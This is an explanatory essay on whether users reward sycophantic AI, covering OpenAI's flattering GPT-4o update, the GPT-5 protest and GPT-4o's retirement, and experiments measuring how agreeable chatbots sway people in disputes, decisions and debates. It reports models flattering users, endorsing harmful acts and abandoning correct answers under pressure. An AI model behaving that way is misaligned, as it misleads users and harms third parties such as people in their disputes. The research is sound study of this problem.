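The A/B result is the best evidence in this episode that users reward agreeableness, because it measures what many people did, not just what they said. But between the old version and HH, OpenAI had also worked on the model's memory, coding and access to fresh information, so users may have returned for any of these. Separating the effects would require two versions that differ only in how agreeable they are.

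The tests were also short. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A compliment that pleases someone at first may annoy them a week later. People take even longer to recognise bad advice. The café owner might give a thumbs-up to an answer that praises her plan for a second shop, open the shop because of it, and run out of cash many months later.

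A small test also cannot show how users react when everyone gets the same model. A user who receives one overblown compliment in private may enjoy it. But on the weekend of the release, users compared their compliments online and competed to get sillier ones. They could then see that ChatGPT praised everyone the same way, so the praise meant much less to them.

Rare harms are hard to detect too. After August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test with 10,000 people in each group would include about seven cases among users of the old version. If the new version doubled the rate, its group would have about 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In any case, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress that spring. The Times found nearly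 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These reports don't establish how often ChatGPT caused the crisis, and OpenAI has said that this remains uncertain.

Even a longer test would not settle what a return visit means. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said that the company cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came to do. The company also tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, which it said showed that ChatGPT was useful enough to come back to. But people also return to things that aren't good for them. OpenAI and MIT had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month, and those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. MIT Media Lab stresses that these correlations are not causal, and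 lonely people may just use ChatGPT more. Either way, counting daily visits as a sign of satisfaction would include these heavy users.

### GPT-5 and the August protest

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. It had trained the new model to be less sycophantic by scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares GPT-4o with gpt-5-main, the fast version of GPT-5 that took over its role:

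| Measure | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy score on fixed test conversations (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.052 |
| Sycophancy in real conversations, free users | baseline | 69% lower |
| Sycophancy in real conversations, paying users | baseline | 75% lower |
| Factual claims that contain an error | baseline | 26% lower |
| Answers with at least one major factual error | baseline | 44% lower |
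| Short factual questions answered correctly, without web access | 44% | 46% |

OpenAI produced all of these figures itself. If it tested for sycophancy with a scorer similar to the one it used in training, the improvement on the fixed conversations may overstate what users would notice. GPT-5 made considerably fewer errors in answers to typical ChatGPT prompts, but it did little better on short questions without web access. Still, users got a more accurate and less agreeable model, and OpenAI removed the old one from the menu on the same day.

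Many GPT-4o users were furious. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that users found GPT-5 colder and that one compared it to an "overworked secretary". Another wrote on Reddit, "I literally lost my only friend overnight with no warning." Nearly 5,000 Reddit users joined one thread, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits*. They disliked the formal tone, but they also complained about shorter answers and stricter message limits, which gave even users who didn't want an agreeable model a reason to protest.

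Altman told users on Reddit that OpenAI would restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers and, as DesignRush quotes him, "watch usage to determine how long to support it". He also wrote that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. Free users remained on GPT-5.

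The protest shows that some people were strongly attached to GPT-4o, but it is poor evidence of how many. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time, so 5,000 people in a thread were fewer than one in 100,000. Some users may also have cancelled their subscriptions. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) links the model's return to those losses. A cancellation is a stronger signal than a complaint because it costs OpenAI money, but it gives more weight to the tastes of paying customers, since free users had no subscription to cancel.

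### Making GPT-5 warmer

On 15 August OpenAI announced that it would restore some of the warmth by adding small touches to GPT-5, such as "Good question" and "Great start". OpenAI said its internal tests had shown no rise in sycophancy, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. If that is right, a company can change how friendly a model sounds without making it much more likely to agree with a false claim.

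Another concern was unhealthy emotional reliance. In October OpenAI published results from a test of how well its models avoid encouraging it. On a scale where 1 is best, the 15 August version of GPT-5 scored 0.507, and an update released on 3 October scored 0.976.

That month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". Four employees with access to the company's Slack told the Times that Turley had written of "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This is the clearest sign in the episode that OpenAI's managers thought a less agreeable model was driving users away. They may have been wrong about the cause, since Google's Gemini was gaining ground quickly and had briefly topped the app store after Google released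 a popular image generator.

In December Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to the Journal. The signals included one-click feedback, the kind OpenAI had blamed for the April update. The company said it now balanced such feedback with expert review and extensive testing, to make ChatGPT warmer without making it overly agreeable.

OpenAI also let users choose a warmer ChatGPT. After the April rollback, it had promised a choice of default personalities, and by late 2025 people could pick styles such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". OpenAI (2026) describes further controls for warmth and enthusiasm and says that feedback from GPT-4o's users directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the models that followed GPT-5.

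Whether such settings protect accuracy depends on what they change. Researchers at MIT distinguish between verbal sycophancy, which adds flattery and reassurance to the wording, and numerical sycophancy, which moves the answer towards what the user believes. A "friendly" setting that adds only verbal sycophancy would still tell the café owner about the cash shortfall, but more kindly, while one that adds numerical sycophancy would change the forecast. Instructions to agree strongly with users greatly reduced accuracy in Naveed and Fain's tests, so a changed forecast is a real possibility. Raphaël Raux, one of the MIT researchers, says in LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* that developers reveal little about how they adjust sycophancy or whether the adjustments help.

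### The retirement and the 0.1%

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that its newer models now had the warmth and creative support that GPT-4o's users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Developers could keep using the model through the API.

The 0.1% figure is a poor measure of how many people still wanted GPT-4o, because most users had no way to choose it. The model was available only to people who paid at least $20 a month, and they had to select it from a submenu for each new chat, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima. If the 0.1% refers to ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, it comes to about 900,000 people, or 1.8% of its 50 million subscribers. The figure also leaves out anyone who used GPT-4o but not on the day of the count.

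Even 1.8% is a small share of people whose default had once been GPT-4o. Most subscribers evidently didn't prefer it enough to open a submenu. But they hadn't necessarily chosen the more accurate model, since OpenAI had made that choice for them in August and people tend to keep defaults. A fairer test would have required every user to pick between the two models, with neither selected in advance.

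Safety concerns, as well as low use, led OpenAI to retire GPT-4o. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that the company had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm and wanted to move users to safer models. A judge had recently combined 13 lawsuits about ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed another person. Some of GPT-4o's supporters believed it was good for users. One, a marketer in Arizona, said a conversation with it had talked him out of suicide.

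The announcement set off a second protest. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) attributes it partly to the newer model's comparatively cold personality, which implies that OpenAI's efforts to restore the warmth had not satisfied everyone. More than 20,000 people signed petitions. This time OpenAI went ahead with the withdrawal. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that on 11 March the company also removed GPT-5.1, one of the two models it had made warmer after the first protest.

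### Did users reward the flattery?

One reading of the episode is that users reward flattery. The A/B tests support it, as does the jump in daily users that staff credited to training on users' choices. Another is that a vocal minority was attached to one model while most people moved to a more capable one with little complaint. The low use of GPT-4o in 2026 fits this second reading, and so does ChatGPT's growth from 700 million weekly users in August 2025 to about 900 million in February 2026, after its default model had become less sycophantic. Growth is weak evidence, however, because ChatGPT might have grown faster with GPT-4o as its default.

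Public complaints seem to have driven both of OpenAI's reversals. In April it withdrew a version that its test users had liked, and it gave no figures suggesting that people had started to leave. In August it brought back a model that it considered worse in most ways. The people who complained in April wanted less flattery, whereas many of those who complained in August wanted their warm companion back. Neither group necessarily represented the hundreds of millions of users who did not complain.

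A blind comparison better shows what people thought of the two models when they weren't protesting. Surge AI, which sells human evaluations and training data to AI companies, paid for its own study of 850 conversations shortly after GPT-5's release. Its 490 evaluators wrote personal prompts, such as requests for sensitive advice or complaints about a bad day, and compared answers from both models without knowing which was which. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% tied.

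Surge AI calls this a clear preference for GPT-4o, but a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in eight if people liked the models equally. The choice of topics also favoured GPT-4o, since the study left out science and advanced reasoning, so a strong preference for the more sycophantic model should have shown up here.

The evaluators' reasons suggest that warmth and flattery are different. They reported some degree of sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's answers and 2% of GPT-5's, and some of them marked GPT-4o down for it. One wanted practical advice on dating and got reassurance instead. People who preferred GPT-4o tended to praise its natural phrasing and emotional intelligence. They also found it less robotic, although they flagged both models for sounding robotic more than half the time. But the evaluators were paid and judged single conversations, so the study doesn't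 measure how months of daily praise would affect someone's loyalty.

Users who discussed sycophancy on Reddit were about equally divided. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. They estimated that 9.5% of the discussion was negative about sycophancy and 10% was positive. Their method relied on lists of keywords and emotional words, which can easily misclassify sarcasm, and people who post about ChatGPT's personality are not typical users.

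The posts are more useful for showing how the two camps behaved. Some users tested ChatGPT with deliberately bad business ideas, saw it approve them all and switched to a rival. Others wrote custom instructions telling it to challenge them, a subject that came up in about 8% of the discussion. Those who valued the validation were often dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation, and several knew that ChatGPT was being agreeable. They wanted comfort, and a model with fewer factual errors did not necessarily serve them better.

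GPT-4o's history can't show how common each type of user is, because OpenAI always changed the model's agreeableness together with its abilities, price or place in the menu. Experiments can provide better evidence, and researchers have since compared GPT-4o directly with GPT-5.2, with money at stake.

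## Personal advice: experiments in which people chose the agreeable AI

Experimenters can isolate the effect of agreeableness by giving people the same model with different instructions, telling one version to take the user's side and another not to, and seeing which version people prefer. When the subject is a personal problem, such as a quarrel with a sister, people have usually preferred the agreeable version. Most of this evidence comes from overlapping teams, largely at Stanford and Oxford, that all used GPT-4o, so it is weaker than the same number of independent experiments would provide.

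### How often models take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorse what users have done or plan to do. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. The tests ran between March and August 2025, so they don't describe the newest models. They used three sets of messages:

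- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a human answer from either a popular Reddit comment or a professional advice columnist
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers judge who was at fault (in all 2,000, the verdict went against the poster)
- 6,560 statements that mention potentially harmful acts, such as lying about having sent some documents

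The models sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit disputes. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch. Reddit users said visitors should take their rubbish with them, but GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable". In the third set, 47% of the answers that took a clear position endorsed the harmful act.

In the most quoted result, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Press accounts differ on what this means. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* says a model is 49% more likely than a human to affirm the user's view, while The Decoder reports gaps in percentage points above a human rate of 39%.

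The second reading is correct. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title gives the counts for the advice requests. Of the 943 human answers that clearly approved or disapproved, 369 (39.1%) approved. The models' approval rates ranged from 77.2% to 94.3% and averaged 87.4%, 48 percentage points above the human rate. The models were therefore more than twice as likely to approve as people were. If they had been only 49% more likely, they would have averaged about 58%, which is lower than any of them scored. According to Stanford University (2026), the 49% covers both the advice requests and the Reddit disputes. The human rate in those disputes was zero by design, so a relative increase can't be calculated for them.

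The percentage-point figure leaves out every answer that neither openly approved nor openly disapproved, because human checkers couldn't reliably tell implicit approval from neutrality. That removes 68% of the human answers and between 57% and 86% of each model's. Across all answers in the preprint's data, the models openly approved in about 25% and people in 12%, while the models openly disapproved in about 3% and people in 19%. The gap therefore comes at least as much from the models disapproving less often as from their approving more often. Popular Reddit comments may also be blunter than the advice most people get from friends.

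### What agreement did to people in a dispute

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes posted on Reddit. In one, the poster told their parents at a family Christmas that their wife was six weeks pregnant. The poster's brother was hosting, and the brother's wife had miscarried three weeks earlier. Some participants read a reply saying they had done nothing wrong, and the others read one saying they were in the wrong. Reddit users had judged against the poster in all four disputes, but participants didn't know this.

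In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers told one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They told both to stay polite and empathic.

After the live conversations, people who had talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. The effects were larger for the imaginary disputes, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for making amends. Participants in those experiments also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of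 those who had read the agreeable one.

People nevertheless liked the agreeable version more. In the live experiment, they rated the quality of its answers 0.46 points higher and their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 0.61 points higher. They also trusted its competence and integrity more, by a little over 0.4 points each.

Some replies to the imaginary disputes had a warm, chatty style and others a neutral one. The style made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and it made little difference to how they rated the reply. This supports the distinction between warmth and flattery in Surge AI's comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5. The researchers also told some participants that a person had written the reply. Those participants rated its quality about 0.6 points higher than participants who thought it came from an AI, but the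 label didn't change how much the reply swayed them.

Participants also didn't seem to notice that the agreeable version was biased. In the live experiment, 7% of those who used it spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who used the critical version. In the experiment that measured perceived objectivity, people who thought the adviser was more objective were more swayed by its agreement.

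### Agreement against what?

These results don't show that people prefer agreement to accuracy. In the live experiment, the researchers fixed both verdicts before the participant typed anything. They also chose kinds of dispute in which reasonable arguments could support either side. In such disputes, a chatbot that always finds the user at fault may be wrong as often as one that always finds the user blameless. A preference of half a point on a seven-point scale also seems fairly mild, given that the other chatbot called the participants' conduct morally unacceptable.

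The imaginary disputes are a better test because the critical reply matched the verdict on Reddit. But a popular verdict on a family quarrel is a weaker standard than an exam answer or a thermometer reading, and participants were judging a stranger's quarrel.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version. They found that people often took neutral answers as approval, which makes neutrality hard to define. To compare their two versions with ordinary chatbots, they had GPT-4o and GPT-5 continue the participants' conversations without the special instructions. Both models endorsed users at rates much closer to the agreeable version's than to the critical version's. The agreeable version is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the chatbots people were using at the time, and the critical version was unlike any popular product.

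### A choice between three versions

A later paper, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), did include a neutral version. It reports five studies with 3,075 people. The researchers gave GPT-4o the same instructions about tone and format in every condition and varied only its response to the user's views. The sycophantic version agreed with the user, the neutral one presented several perspectives without taking a side, and the challenging one questioned the user's reasoning. Instructions alone didn't make GPT-4o neutral, so the researchers ran each answer through the model a second time to remove any remaining validation.

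In the fifth study, 500 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on. They exchanged three messages with each version, labelled Model A, B and C and presented in random order, then chose the one they would most want to keep talking to. The sycophantic version won 54.6% of the choices, compared with about 33% expected by chance. Because more than half the participants chose it, its win can't be explained by the other two versions splitting the vote. The result didn't depend on which version people tried first or what they talked about.

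People who chose the sycophantic version were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging version to say that it was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging version were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. The three groups were about equally likely to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

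Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that people chose the sycophantic version for how it made them feel rather than for the quality of its advice. The data support a slightly weaker conclusion. If people in every group mentioned usefulness about equally often, some who chose the sycophantic version did think its advice was the most useful. They may have been wrong, but they wouldn't have thought they were giving up good advice for comfort. This matters to a company deciding what to build because such users won't look for better advice elsewhere.

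The other 45.4% preferred a version that didn't take their side. OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o protests partly by letting users pick a personality. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to be enough on its own, because most people will pick a sycophantic one. That is a fair concern about protecting users, but if nearly half of potential customers want something else, a company could still do well by selling a less agreeable assistant.

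### What people said they wanted from an AI

In the first two studies in the same paper, what people asked for differed from what the sycophantic version gave them. In the first, 228 people described a personal situation and rated how important various kinds of support would be from someone close to them or from an AI. Ratings for emotional support were 0.77 standard deviations higher when it came from a person than from an AI, and ratings for validation were 0.64 higher. Practical advice and new perspectives were about equally important from both.

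In the second study, 391 people discussed their situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral version. The sycophantic version scored 0.54 standard deviations higher on emotional support and 0.73 higher on validation, but had no detectable advantage in information. Its advantages were therefore in the kinds of support that people had said they would rather get from a friend.

These are stated preferences, and people may not like to admit that they want comfort from a computer, or may not realize it until they get it. Many people who asked about a job or a marriage presumably wanted to feel better as well as to decide well. If so, an assistant that made them feel better gave them part of what they wanted, and choosing it was not simply a mistake.

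### Three weeks of agreement

The fourth study is the best test so far of whether flattery loses its appeal over time. It followed 1,364 American adults, most of whom had 12 conversations with one version of the chatbot over three weeks, while a control group had none. The researchers picked topics in which people had done, or were considering, something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep.

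Users of the sycophantic version felt more understood than users of the other versions did, and this feeling grew over the three weeks even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. They also found it more helpful, felt better after using it and were more inclined to follow its advice. By the end, they were nearly as willing to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than among users of the neutral version.

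There were small signs of harm. Users of the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral version, although they spent no less time with other people. The benefits were mostly limited to the conversations. For example, users of the sycophantic version did not feel more understood by the people around them.

In the chatbot groups, 84% of people completed all 12 conversations, with no significant difference between versions. But attendance is a poor measure of whether agreeableness brings people back here, because participants were paid to take part, received a $10 bonus for completing every session, and had no rival chatbot to switch to.

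### Whether warnings help

If people choose agreeable AI because they mistake it for an impartial adviser, telling them about its bias should make it less attractive. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,610 people. Everyone discussed a real conflict with the same agreeable version of GPT-4o, and only the banner above the chat differed.

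One group saw no banner, and a second group's banner said only that the chatbot was an AI and not a human. A third group's banner added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth group saw this warning plus a statement that such behaviour has harmed people's relationships and well-being. The table shows the effect of each banner in standard deviations, compared with no banner:

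| Outcome | "This is AI" | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | no clear effect | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its competence | no clear effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | no clear effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | no clear effect | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
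| Willingness to make amends | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

None of the effects in the last two rows is statistically significant. The banners also didn't change how much people felt understood and cared for, which may explain why the agreeable version kept most of its appeal.

The two explicit warnings slightly reduced people's intention to use the chatbot again, by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations. Judging from the margins of error that Cheng and colleagues published, agreement had raised this intention by about 0.31 standard deviations in their live experiment, compared with the critical version. A warning would therefore cancel between a third and half of that advantage. This is a rough comparison across two experiments, but it suggests that users who had been warned would still lean towards the agreeable version.

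The paper concludes that warnings change how people see the chatbot without reducing its influence on them, but the evidence for this contrast is weaker than the title implies. The paper treats a drop of 0.11 in trust as a real change and a drop of 0.09 in people's belief that they were right as no reliable change, though the two drops are nearly the same size. Before the experiment, the researchers set 0.15 as the smallest effect worth caring about. The 95% confidence intervals for the two explicit warnings include reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20 in people's belief that they were right, so a worthwhile effect remains possible. A simpler summary that fits the results is that the warnings slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot and perhaps reduced its influence a little less.

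Stronger warnings might do more. The researchers suggest that people may accept that a chatbot flatters others but doubt that it is flattering them. A banner gives people a reason to be suspicious in general, but no way to check a chatbot's answer about whether they were at fault in a particular quarrel.

### From a preference to a market

Cheng and colleagues write that sycophancy "drives engagement" and that market forces alone are unlikely to reduce the harm. Their experiments make this plausible but didn't measure engagement. Participants gave ratings a few minutes after a single conversation, and saying they would return didn't commit them to doing so. The choice between three versions is better evidence because people had tried the alternatives, but they chose after a few short exchanges and weren't committed to their choice. To measure retention, researchers would have to let unpaid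 users switch freely between versions for several months. OpenAI's test of HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, comes closest to this but was less controlled.

It is also hard to infer from these experiments what a company would gain from a small change in its assistant's attitude to users. The researchers gave each version a fixed attitude, whereas real assistants vary by degrees and from one question to the next. None of the versions had instructions to agree with users who were right and disagree with those who were wrong. An accurate adviser would do roughly that, and most of its users might find it agreeable most of the time. The neutral version isn't a good substitute for such an adviser, because it withheld a verdict even when one side had clearly behaved badly. Removing every validating phrase may also have made its answers less natural to read.

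Users would find it hard to recognise a more accurate assistant even if one were on offer, because advice about a quarrel is close to a pure credence good, one whose quality is hard to judge even after use. They can't test the advice the way they can run code to see if it works. They can tell straight away how understood they feel, so that is likely to influence their choice more than accuracy does.

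Some of the harm also falls on people who didn't choose the chatbot. If the agreeable chatbot persuades someone not to apologise for the Christmas announcement, the sister-in-law bears much of the harm. Competition for users would do little to protect her, even if those users were perfectly informed.

People can also like an adviser without acting on its advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that neither AI nor human advice changed people's choices when those choices affected their pay. Participants found the AI adviser less annoying and less prone to exaggeration than the human one, but neither adviser made them significantly more confident in their decisions than people who got no advice. The experiment compared AI advisers with human ones, not agreeable advisers with critical ones, so it doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues. It does suggest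 that good ratings can overstate an adviser's influence.

All of these experiments on agreement also concern personal life, where comfort has some value in itself and nobody checks whether the answers are right. People may choose differently when a wrong answer costs them money.

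## Economic decisions, policy debates and writing: does more agreement win more users?

In the experiments on personal advice, participants lost nothing if they got a bad answer. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), decisions could affect participants' pay in 24 of the 30 tasks. Participants estimated a tax bill, invested money, took on dull paid work and decided how much to give a stranger. A chatbot instructed to agree more did not win extra users. If anything, people liked it slightly less than the ordinary version.

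### Thirty decisions and two chatbots

The experiment took place in March 2026 with 1,510 American adults, each of whom completed ten tasks. The researchers took all 30 tasks from an earlier study, so they couldn't pick the ones most likely to give a striking result. In one task, participants had $3 and could send any part of it to another participant. Whatever they sent would double, but there was a 10% chance that it would never arrive. They first said whether they were leaning towards sending a lot or a little. They then decided, either straight away or after chatting with an AI for about three minutes.

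The default chatbot had instructions that imitated an ordinary product such as ChatGPT. The more sycophantic one had the same instructions, plus one to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide". Each ran on GPT-4o in about half of its conversations and on GPT-5.2 in the rest. Every participant used both chatbots and also made some decisions without a chatbot.

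On average, 62% of the default version's arguments supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% of the more sycophantic version's. The default was therefore sycophantic too, but more than a third of its arguments opposed that leaning.

Conlon and Schwardmann compared the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions, to see whether the chatbots pushed them further the way they already leaned. Without a chatbot, the two groups ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. The default chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, while the more sycophantic version narrowed it by 0.03, which could be chance. In tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the default chatbot than when they worked alone.

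The researchers described the experiment to 249 specialists in fields such as economics, psychology and computer science. About 85% correctly predicted that the default AI would be sycophantic, but 82% wrongly predicted that it would drive people with different leanings further apart. Only 10% predicted that it would narrow the gap by at least as much as it did. They had just answered questions about sycophancy, which may have led them to give it too much weight. Nearly three quarters of those who did predict a narrowing gave answers implying that flattery would backfire, so that more of it would narrow the gap further, but more flattery actually narrowed the gap less.

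Acting on advice is one form of adoption, and the default chatbot did better on that measure. It changed people's decisions, while the more sycophantic version left them about the same as they would have been without a chatbot. This is partly to be expected, since someone who hears that their plan is fine has no reason to change it. But it also suggests why a user might find the sycophantic version less useful.

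### A choice with a small consequence

After each conversation, participants rated how useful and how enjoyable it had been on a five-point scale. They then chose whether a future conversation should use the same chatbot or a different one. For a random 1% of participants (about 15 people), one of these choices took effect in a later task. Nobody knew whose choices would count, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly. Participants didn't know which model or instructions they had used.

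| Measure | More sycophantic version compared with default | GPT-5.2 compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 5) | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Chose the same chatbot again | −1.5 percentage points | +5.6 percentage points |

Overall, people asked for the same chatbot 65% of the time. The rate was 1.5 points lower for the more sycophantic version, but that difference could be due to chance. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about −3.1 to +0.1 points. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that people dislike extra agreement, but it fairly clearly rules out a strong preference for it in these tasks.

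The newer model's advantage was almost four times as large. GPT-5.2 may have given better answers, but its style also differs from GPT-4o's, so the choice doesn't show that people were rewarding accuracy alone. In Surge AI's blind comparison, by contrast, people asking about personal matters slightly preferred GPT-4o to the first version of GPT-5. The subject and OpenAI's changes between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 may each explain some of the difference.

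The choice had a real but very small consequence, a one-in-a-hundred chance of affecting a single short conversation. The chatbots' replies were also usually only about two sentences long. Someone who picks an assistant to talk to every evening for a year might care much more about how agreeable it is, whether they want more agreement or less.

Before each decision, Conlon and Schwardmann also asked participants whether they would rather discuss this task with a chatbot or save the conversation for a later one. This choice also took effect for 1% of people. Participants were more likely to want help with complicated tasks and those that had a right answer, and less likely to want it with moral ones. Afterwards, they also rated conversations as more useful in the tasks where they had asked for one. Most people who want to know their tax bill presumably care more about getting the right number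 than about being praised for their first guess. Because participants could only trade one task for another, the question doesn't show how much they wanted AI help overall.

### Are models becoming more agreeable?

If users rewarded ever more agreement, companies would have a reason to supply it, and we would expect newer models to be more sycophantic than older ones. To check this, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's 60 opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 102 other models from 17 companies. The models included GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

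Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's default, and all were less sycophantic than the version with extra instructions to agree. The first few models in the sample were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but since 2024 there has been no clear trend. The share of supporting arguments fell by an estimated 0.24 percentage points a year, a change well within the range of chance (p = 0.766).

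This test covers only a model's first reply, so it would miss a model that starts out balanced but gives in when the user argues. About 27% of the replies contained no argument for or against the user's leaning, and the researchers counted these as evenly balanced. They also had to switch to a newer AI rater for models added after April 2026, which could hide a small change.

Even a perfectly measured flat trend would not show that users are content, because companies also respond to lawsuits, bad publicity and their own safety policies, as OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering GPT-4o update showed.

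### The missing version

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point", the amount of something beyond which people don't want any more. Their experiment can't establish this because it had no version that agreed less than the default. A simple model shows the difficulty. Let *s* be the share of supporting arguments and *s*\* the share that users like best, and suppose that approval falls with the square of the distance between them:

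approval = −*k*(*s* − *s*\*)²

The default, at 62%, beats the more sycophantic version, at 77%, whenever *s*\* is below the halfway point of 69.5%, so users might like 68% best, or 62%, or an even-handed 50%. A near-tie could also mean that *k* is small and people hardly care how much the chatbot agrees. Researchers need to test a chatbot that agrees less than the default to tell these possibilities apart.

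Naveed and Fain randomly assigned 200 Americans to their accuracy-first version of GPT-5.4-mini, the default or one of two agreeable versions. Participants discussed three proposals with the chatbot: stronger content moderation by social media companies, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. After each discussion, they rated on a five-point scale how satisfied they were, how much they trusted the chatbot and how respectfully it had treated their view.

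The most accurate version was the least popular. Its average satisfaction rating was 3.76, compared with 4.41 for the default, and its average trust rating was 3.73, compared with 4.26. The table shows each version's accuracy under pressure and its ratings relative to the default. The accuracy figures come from the separate test in which a user kept arguing for a wrong answer. The relative ratings are adjusted for the topic and for participants' initial opinion, confidence and familiarity with it.

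| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Satisfaction | Respect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 81.9% | −0.64 | −0.78 |
| Default | 59.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Mildly agreeable | 44.7% | −0.17 | −0.07 |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% | −0.12 | +0.03 |

The penalty for the accuracy-first version is far too large to be chance. The differences between the default and the two agreeable versions (calculated here from the published comparisons with the accuracy-first version) are not statistically significant. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest preference for or against more agreement.

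The default version was already quite agreeable. On two-answer survey questions, its answer matched the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the accuracy-first version and 89.5% for the strongly agreeable one. A model unaffected by the user's view would match it about half the time.

These results don't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the accuracy scores come from factual questions and the ratings come from policy debates, which have no answer key. Participants who used the accuracy-first version saw it question their views on plastic bags, but had no chance to see it keep a correct answer that the other versions would have abandoned.

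Participants' confidence in their opinion also fell more often with the accuracy-first version, in 13.9% of discussions compared with 3.6% with the default, although this result becomes borderline after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. Some doubt about a four-day week may be reasonable, but people don't necessarily enjoy becoming less certain. The versions didn't differ detectably in how often people changed their opinions, which happened in about 37% of discussions.

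### When accuracy makes no visible difference

In Naveed and Fain's email-writing study, a better adviser could have produced a better result. The 198 participants wrote to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and to a property manager about noisy neighbours. The chatbot could give feedback on the emails but not rewrite them.

The accuracy-first version was likely to give more honest feedback than the default. In a separate test, the researchers compared each version's feedback on a piece of work with and without a comment from the user, such as that they "really like" it. Where the feedback differed, it was more positive after the comment 94.7% of the time for the default and 65.2% of the time for the accuracy-first version, so the comment still swayed the accuracy-first version, but less often.

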